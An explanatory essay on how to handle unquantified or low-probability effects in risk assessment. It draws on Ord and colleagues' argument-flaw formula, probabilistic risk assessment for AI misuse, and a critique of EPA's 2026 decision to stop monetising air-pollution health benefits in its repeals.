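Sometimes an assessor has an estimate that is close to zero and has to decide whether to trust it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, later published in a journal in 2010, argue that such an estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

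A report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is right. Suppose that is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the chance of catastrophe. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

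One in a thousand may be generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals do, and many flawed papers never come to be retracted. To make the estimate less arbitrary, they split soundness into three parts:

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct)

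In an invented example, the theory, model and calculation behind a risk estimate have probabilities of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.999 of being sound. The chance that all three are sound is 98.8 per cent, which leaves a 1.2 per cent chance of a flaw. Omitting a harm is a flaw in the model. An AI developer might calculate a 1-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, but believe there is a 5 per cent chance that the assessment missed an important route to one, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if it did. The total risk would then be about 1 in 2,000, roughly 50 times the calculated risk.

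Ord and colleagues accept that a flawed argument could just as easily overstate an ordinary risk as understate it, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. No argument can ever be certain, but they say that a second, independent argument helps. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million.

The weakest input is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that, in the debate over whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small adds almost nothing to the total, so the estimate depends on the second term. But a mistake in a proof of safety doesn't make black holes likely. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake, the risk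 stays below one in a billion if P(X | not A) is below one in a million. The formula doesn't settle whether it is, and physicists could reasonably disagree.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Several groups are adapting the nuclear industry's methods to AI. Murray and colleagues calculate the harm from one type of attack as

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

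They first estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then estimate how it changes when attackers have a model that reaches a given benchmark score. Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 5 per cent succeed and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 60 and the success rate to 10 per cent, the harm is $48 million, so the AI adds $28 million. (These figures are invented.)

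Because records of harm caused by AI are scarce, most of the inputs come from experts, who each give a most likely value and a range through a version of the Delphi method. Monte Carlo simulation then combines the ranges. Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, after checking them against human experts. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to cyberattacks.

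The method can put a dollar figure on a harm that a system card would describe only in words. But it covers only chosen scenarios, so any attack outside them still adds nothing to the total. Murray and colleagues intend the method for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and do not claim that it works for diffuse harms such as disruption to jobs. They also find the results hard to check against reality because there is so little data.

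In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) chose breadth over precision, which they defend as giving "a mediocre answer to the right question". Their framework guides an assessor through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, and the parts of society it could affect. For each hazard, the assessor picks a likelihood band and a severity band, both spanning orders of magnitude.

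Even broad bands can be enough to decide whether a safeguard is worth buying. If a hazard has a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 and would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, the expected harm is between $100,000 and $10 million a year. A safeguard that would remove the hazard is clearly worth buying at $50,000 a year and clearly not at $50 million, but the bands are too wide to show whether it is worth $1 million.

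The framework's website, PRA for AI, lists several weaknesses. Assessors may disagree about probabilities, the ready-made examples may narrow their thinking, and the method may miss risks that nobody foresaw. A thorough assessment also takes a lot of time, and AI systems may change before it is finished.

### Is an invented number worse than a blank?

Many people object that a made-up number is worse than none. Readers can see that a blank is a gap, but they trust a guess more once it is in a table, and later readers copy it without the caveats. Anyone with an interest in the outcome can also choose a convenient value.

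The usual argument for entering a rough number is that the sum treats a blank as zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a related point in response to critics who say that probabilities of an AI catastrophe have no objective basis. It argues that risk managers often have to extract rough and disputed probabilities from expert opinion, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the choices. The engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had no large statistical trials to rely on.

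The reply is right about sums, but it doesn't follow that any guess beats zero. Suppose the missing harm is really worth x and the assessor enters g. A blank is wrong by x, and the guess is wrong by the difference between g and x. The guess is therefore closer to the truth when

0 < g < 2x

If the true harm is $20 a tonne, any guess between $0 and $40 is more accurate than leaving the line empty, which counts the harm as zero, while a guess of $60 is less accurate. Guesses in the same range also improve a regulator's choice of how much to abate if marginal abatement costs rise in a straight line, because the loss then depends on the square of the error.

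An assessor who is confident that a missing effect is a harm has reason to enter a deliberately low guess rather than zero. Even a guess of a quarter of the true value removes a quarter of the error that entering zero would leave. If the effect could as easily be a benefit, there is little reason to enter anything other than zero, and giving bounds on both sides is more honest.

Numerical predictions are also easier to test than verbal ones. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cyber damage is hard to disprove, but a prediction of a tenfold increase will soon look wrong if losses stay flat. Numbers can still give guesses false authority, but an assessor can reduce this danger by keeping guesses on separate lines, giving a range for each, and reporting the total with and without them.

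### Combining remedies without double counting

Most assessments have several gaps and need more than one remedy, which makes it easy to count a harm twice. The best protection is to list the missing effects and assign each to a single remedy. For the rule that costs $100 million and has $60 million in quantified benefits, the list might look like this:

| Missing benefit | Remedy | Value |
|---|---|---|
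| Fewer asthma attacks | Expert estimate | $20 million |
| Cleaner rivers | Bounds | $2 million to $6 million |
| Everything else | Break-even analysis | Must be worth $14 million to $18 million |

An assessor who also added 25 per cent of the quantified benefits, or $15 million, would count asthma and rivers twice, because the adder was meant to cover everything missing. An adder can replace the "everything else" line, but it should be less than 25 per cent.

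The $142 from Moore and colleagues' expert survey already reflects what the respondents thought was missing, so adding an allowance for tipping points would count them twice. Similarly, if a government caps warming to prevent a catastrophe, the price it puts on emissions below the cap shouldn't include that catastrophe. An assessor who has raised a risk estimate to allow for missed routes to disaster should reduce that allowance whenever one of those routes is entered separately.

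Wisakanto and colleagues let their categories of hazard overlap on purpose, because most real risks span more than one category and an assessor who misses a risk under "capabilities" may find it under "knowledge". The assessor then has to merge the duplicates before adding up the harms. Summing their upper bounds gives a total that is far more pessimistic than any single bound. If ten independent harms each have a 5 per cent chance of exceeding their upper bounds, the chance that all ten do is about one in ten trillion. A Monte Carlo simulation that draws values for all the harms at once gives a more realistic range, provided that it lets related harms rise and fall together.

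## Judging a decision that rests on unquantified effects

Many official decisions use none of these remedies. An agency describes an important effect in words, leaves it out of the total, and then says it took everything into account. A reviewer has to work out whether the effect influenced the decision. US regulation is the best place to learn how, because federal agencies publish their analyses of major rules, and scholars and courts have examined many of them.

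### How common the problem is

In *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* (2019), law professor Amy Sinden examined 45 benefit-cost analyses that EPA had prepared for major rules over a 13-year period. She chose EPA because people usually regard it as the agency that does this work best. EPA had left significant categories of benefits unquantified in 36 of the 45 analyses (80 per cent), according to her summary in *The Shaky Legal and Policy Foundations of Cost-Benefit Orthodoxy in Environmental Law*, an essay for the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars.

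One obstacle was a lack of data, since scientists have adequately tested only a small share of industrial chemicals. In other cases EPA measured only a small part of a benefit. Critics of its rule on cooling water for power plants complained that it had included only 2 per cent of the fish it tried to count.

The 80 per cent is a share of analyses, so it doesn't measure how much the missing benefits are worth. If a rule's measured benefits are ten times its costs, a missing benefit doesn't affect whether the rule passes. Sinden concludes that agencies can rarely carry out the formal analysis that presidents have asked for, and she sees this as a reason to base standards on health or feasibility instead. Her finding supports that conclusion best for rules whose measured benefits are close to their costs, and the 80 per cent doesn't show how many such rules there are.

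The law professors Masur and Posner worry that unquantified benefits can be given too much weight as well as too little. Their paper *Unquantified Benefits* (2016) describes agencies that report no money value for a rule's benefits, or report one and add that it is incomplete. Some agencies leave out costs too. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Masur and Posner argue that the practice may cause both too little regulation and too much. An agency that wants a rule can say that the unquantified benefits cover any gap between the quantified benefits and the costs. This gives the missing benefits whatever value the agency needs, which is no better founded than counting them as zero.

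The center also reports that the White House budget office reviewed 30 major rules from across the government in the 2023 fiscal year, excluding those that only move federal money from one group to another. Eleven of the 30 lacked a quantified figure for costs, benefits or both.

Leaving a benefit unquantified can be reasonable. EPA once proposed stricter rules to prevent accidents at plants that handle hazardous chemicals. It estimated the cost at $76 million a year but gave no figure for the benefits because, as the American College of Environmental Lawyers reports, the frequency and severity of accidents are hard to predict. A reviewer can still calculate the break-even point. At about $10 million for each death prevented, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented eight deaths a year, or fewer if it also prevented injuries and damage. An agency that weighed the benefit should be able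 to explain why it expects the rule to prevent that much harm.

### What agencies have to consider

President Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to include in their assessments costs and benefits that are difficult to quantify but essential to consider. A second order, from 2011, allows them to consider values such as equity, human dignity and fairness. Sunstein explains in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that under these orders an agency must also show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, unless a statute requires otherwise. Agencies have wide discretion because a paragraph of description may count as consideration, and nobody can sue an agency for violating Executive Order 12866 itself.

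The budget office's manual, Circular A-4, more specifically directs agencies to carry out a break-even analysis, which it calls a threshold analysis, if unquantified effects are likely to be important. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw a 2023 revision of the circular and restore the 2003 edition, which EPA cites in its February 2026 analysis of mercury limits.

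Courts can overturn a rule if the agency's reasoning is arbitrary, and in 2008 a federal appeals court did so because an agency had implicitly counted a benefit as zero. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had set fuel economy standards for light trucks without giving a money value to the resulting cut in carbon dioxide, because it judged that published estimates varied too widely. The court said the value was uncertain but certainly not zero, and noted that the agency had put money values on other uncertain effects, such as traffic congestion and noise.

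The ruling doesn't require a number for every effect. The agency lost partly because it already had a range of estimates, and a challenge over a harm that nobody has studied would be harder to win. The decision came from the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Challenges to national air pollution rules normally go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which may find the reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

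In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that EPA had to consider costs before deciding to regulate mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants. According to Revesz (2019), the Court did not decide how EPA should take benefits into account.

### EPA stops monetising the benefits of cleaner air

On 12 January 2026 EPA published a final rule on emissions from new combustion turbines, which burn fuel to generate electricity. EPA estimated the cost to industry but put no dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (those under 2.5 micrometres across, which can cause heart and lung disease when inhaled). Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, called this omission a major departure from precedent. EPA has since applied the change to other rules. According to the campaign group EDF (2026), these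 include standards for ships that carry liquid cargo.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) write that these two pollutants have accounted for most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation for several decades. Their paper, *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, is a reply to EPA from Resources for the Future, the institute behind the GIVE model. It quotes EPA's 2024 announcement of a stricter limit on fine particles, which put net benefits at up to $46 billion in 2032 and health benefits at up to $77 for every dollar spent. Those figures imply a cost of about $0.6 billion, which is how much worse off the rule would appear to make the country if the health benefits were left blank.

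EPA defends the change mainly by arguing that its past practice suggested more confidence in the dollar figures than the science could support, particularly now that the air is cleaner and the remaining effects are less certain. It objects to having published single estimates where it could have given ranges, and it intends to report only tonnes of emissions until it trusts its models enough to monetise the effects. EPA has also told critics that not monetising an effect is different from not considering it.

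Hubbell and Krupnick answer that EPA has published ranges for decades. Its BenMAP software estimates deaths and illnesses from air pollution and calculates how uncertain each estimate is. EPA also worked with the budget office to survey experts about the link between fine particles and early death, and used the answers in dozens of analyses. Hubbell led the EPA team that developed BenMAP, so he is defending his own work, but anyone can check these points in EPA's earlier publications.

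EPA is right that the estimates are less certain than its press releases suggested. It notes that the best studies of deaths from fine particles sometimes differ by a factor of two or more, and that publishing two results side by side doesn't capture the full uncertainty. It also cites a 2024 review by its Science Advisory Board, which repeatedly urged it to improve how it presents uncertainty. But the board recommended pooling the studies into a single estimate with a range, which doesn't support publishing no estimate at all.

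Another of EPA's reasons is its doubt that improving air that already meets the national standard has benefits worth counting. EPA describes the standard as the divide between clean and unacceptable air. Resources for the Future replies that the standard is a policy decision rather than a level at which harm stops. EPA itself wrote in 2024 that studies continue to support a straight-line relationship between fine particles and deaths, with no safe threshold, though it acknowledged more uncertainty below 8 micrograms per cubic metre, just under the current limit of 9. Even if EPA's doubts about low concentrations are justified, they are no reason to leave out the benefits in places where the air is worse than the standard.

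EPA also objects that fine particles and ozone supplied most of the benefits of rules aimed at other pollutants. The objection is fair as a matter of disclosure, because the public should know when a mercury rule's benefits exceed its costs mainly because it reduces other pollutants. Regulating the particles directly might also be cheaper. Neither point changes the value of preventing a death, which is the same whatever the rule was meant to do.

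The most telling point in the reply is that cost estimates are uncertain too, partly because nobody can predict which cheaper ways of cutting pollution companies will find. Hubbell and Krupnick found only six lines on cost uncertainty in the turbine analysis, ending with a remark that the cost estimates may be too high. EPA gave a range of costs, but the range reflected different assumptions about how many turbines companies would build. EPA therefore removed the benefits because they were uncertain but kept the costs, which were also uncertain.

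### How the mercury repeal applied the change

In February 2026, EPA repealed parts of a 2024 rule on toxic emissions from power plants. The repeal more than triples the mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. It also triples the limit for particles that carry other toxic metals and removes a requirement to monitor those particles continuously.

In its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal* (2026), EPA estimates that the power industry will save $670 million between 2028 and 2037, or about $78 million a year, at a 3 per cent discount rate. EPA states that the net benefits of the repeal "are the cost savings".

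Net benefits should be what remains after subtracting the harm, but here EPA subtracted nothing. With this method, any repeal that saves companies money has a positive net benefit, however many people it harms, and any new rule that costs them money has a negative one. The total therefore can't show whether the repeal is worthwhile. Any evidence that EPA weighed the health effects has to be in the text around the total.

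There is some evidence of this for mercury. EPA expects the repeal to raise mercury emissions from power plants by 1,531 pounds in 2035, or 23 per cent. It gives no monetary value but argues that the risk is low. An earlier study estimated that people who live on fish from a lake near three lignite plants were exposed to 6 per cent of the level that EPA considers unlikely to do appreciable harm. Readers can check or dispute that argument. EPA also concedes that the effects of toxic pollutants are not necessarily "small, insignificant, or nonexistent" just because they are difficult to quantify.

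EPA's treatment of fine particles and ozone is much weaker. It modelled how the repeal would change both pollutants across the country, on a 12-kilometre grid, for three separate years. The largest increase in fine particles was about 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre, and in a few places and years the air became slightly cleaner. In earlier analyses EPA fed results like these into BenMAP to estimate deaths and illnesses, and then gave those a money value. This time it stopped before estimating the deaths, even though the reasons it gave in January were mostly about money values.

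EPA does describe these changes as small and "dwarfed" by the improvement in air quality since 2022. That comparison is wrong because the improvement happens with or without the repeal, so it cannot make up for any harm the repeal does.

A break-even calculation would have been a better test. If each death is valued at about $10 million, eight extra deaths a year would cancel the annual saving of $78 million. Eight more deaths would be undetectable in national statistics, since about 3 million people die in the United States each year, but EPA's software could estimate them. The modelled changes in pollution are so small that the repeal may well pass this test, but readers of EPA's executive summary cannot tell because it contains no such calculation.

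The saving itself depends on how EPA measures it:

| Measure of the saving | Millions of dollars a year | Deaths a year that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Power companies' spending | 78 | 8 |
| Labour, fuel, equipment and other real resources, without taxes and other transfers | 43 | 4 |
| Effects across the whole economy | 58 | 6 |

(The last column is arithmetic at $10 million a death. The third measure starts in 2026 rather than 2028, so the rows are not strictly comparable.)

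EPA calculates net benefit using the first and largest of these figures, although it says the figure does not measure cost to society. The figure is also uncertain. EPA lists doubts about future electricity demand, gas prices, power companies' plans and the cost of pollution controls. It concludes that these doubts do not change its overall confidence in the results, although it drew the opposite conclusion from its doubts about health.

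The third measure raises a similar problem. To calculate it, EPA traced the indirect savings from cheaper electricity generation through industries that the rule doesn't regulate, but left out the indirect harm from pollutants that the rule doesn't target.

EPA gave carbon dioxide no value either, in line with guidance under a 2025 executive order on energy. It warns that monetising the effects of greenhouse gases could lead to bad decisions through "overreliance on highly uncertain values". That danger is real, but it also applies to relying on a value of zero. The warning is close to the argument that the highway agency lost with in 2008.

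### How much the larger repeals leave out

The mercury repeal is small compared with two others in 2026. In February EPA withdrew its 2009 endangerment finding, the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health, and with it the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. In September it repealed most of the limits on carbon dioxide from power plants that burn fossil fuels. Steven Jones (2026), in *EPA Emissions Repeal*, reports that EPA claims the power plant repeal, part of which was due to take effect on 16 November, will save about $310 billion.

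Both repeals also affect ordinary air pollution, because they change which cars people buy and how much coal and gas power companies burn. Neal Fann, Daniel Mork and Bryan Hubbell estimated the health effects in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published on 3 November 2026. For the power plant repeal, they found that the lost health benefits alone are worth more than double the savings EPA claims. When they included vehicles and climate damage, the lost benefits exceeded the savings by over five times, or more than $3.4 trillion.

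They also expect 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050, an average of 5,000 a year. That figure covers proposed changes as well as final ones, including weaker limits on ordinary pollutants from cars, so it isn't the death toll of the two repeals alone.

All of these are model estimates. Fann and his co-authors had to predict car sales, power generation, and how pollution moves through the air and affects health, and an error at any step carries through to the total. The results also depend on the assumption that electricity demand will keep rising, and a planned report will test slower growth in data centres. The "more than double" figure comes from dividing a health estimate from one set of models by a cost estimate from another. The institute's own figures for the net cost of the vehicle repeal also differ, with more than $700 billion in one article in the series and more than $800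 billion on the project's summary page. The vehicle estimates cover only light vehicles, although EPA also ended the standards for heavier ones.

For the power plant repeal, though, the conclusion can hold even if the estimate is far off. If the health estimate were double the true value, the lost health benefits would still roughly equal the savings, before counting any climate damage. EPA cited differences of about this size between studies as a reason not to give a number. Defending the repeal on economic grounds therefore requires rejecting more than half of the estimated health benefits and also arguing that the climate damage is negligible. The estimate shows that the missing effect is large enough to decide the question, though it doesn't prove that the repeal is harmful.

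The Conservation Law Foundation's *By Revoking the Endangerment Finding, Trump is Putting Us All in Danger* reports that soon after the endangerment repeal, the foundation and other health and environmental groups sued to challenge it. A court can decide such a case without ruling on the economics. Hubbell and Krupnick acknowledge that the law often doesn't allow an agency to base its decision on estimated costs and benefits. When it doesn't, the analysis serves mainly to justify the decision to the public, so the public has good reason to check it.

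### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can ask the same four questions about any assessment that leaves something out, whether it concerns a power plant, a carbon price or an AI model.

1. Is the omission stated beside the total?
2. Does the assessment give its direction?
3. Would a plausible value change the decision?
4. Do the costs have to meet the same standard of certainty as the benefits?

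An agency should state what it left out wherever people will read the total, including in the press release. EPA did this well in the mercury analysis, where it listed the unmonetised effects directly under the table of costs, but did much worse when it announced the vehicle repeal. The Regulatory Review's *EPA's Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society* (2026) reports that EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, announced savings of $1.3 trillion and did not mention almost $1.5 trillion of costs in EPA's own analysis. By EPA's figures, the repeal would leave the country $180 billion worse off, before counting climate damage. A reviewer who checked only for unquantified effects would have missed these costs, because EPA had quantified them.

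An assessment should state whether leaving out the unquantified effects makes the total too high or too low. A sentence such as "some effects could not be quantified" is of little use because it omits this. EPA did better in the mercury analysis by calling the missing effects "disbenefits", which makes it clear that the true net benefit is lower than the stated one. If some missing effects would raise the total and others would lower it, the assessment should list the two groups separately and state which is likely to be larger, or that nobody knows.

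The most important question is whether a plausible value for the effect would change the decision, because this shows whether anybody weighed the effect or only mentioned it. The reviewer looks for a break-even figure, a range or an argument that the effect is too small to matter. If the analysis has none of these, the reviewer can often work out a break-even figure from the published costs in a few minutes. For an AI model that passed its safety tests, the reviewer asks whether a bad result in an untested category would have delayed the release or required more safeguards. If no result could have changed the decision, the category carried no weight in it, even if the documentation describes the category at length.

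A reviewer can test an agency's stated reason for omitting one effect by applying it to the costs and benefits the agency kept. If the agency omits deaths because studies differ by a factor of two, the reviewer checks whether its cost estimates differ by as much. If they do, the agency can omit both, which leaves no total, or report both with ranges. Applying a standard unevenly can also favor stricter rules, as when an agency counts every speculative health benefit but only the costs companies can document.
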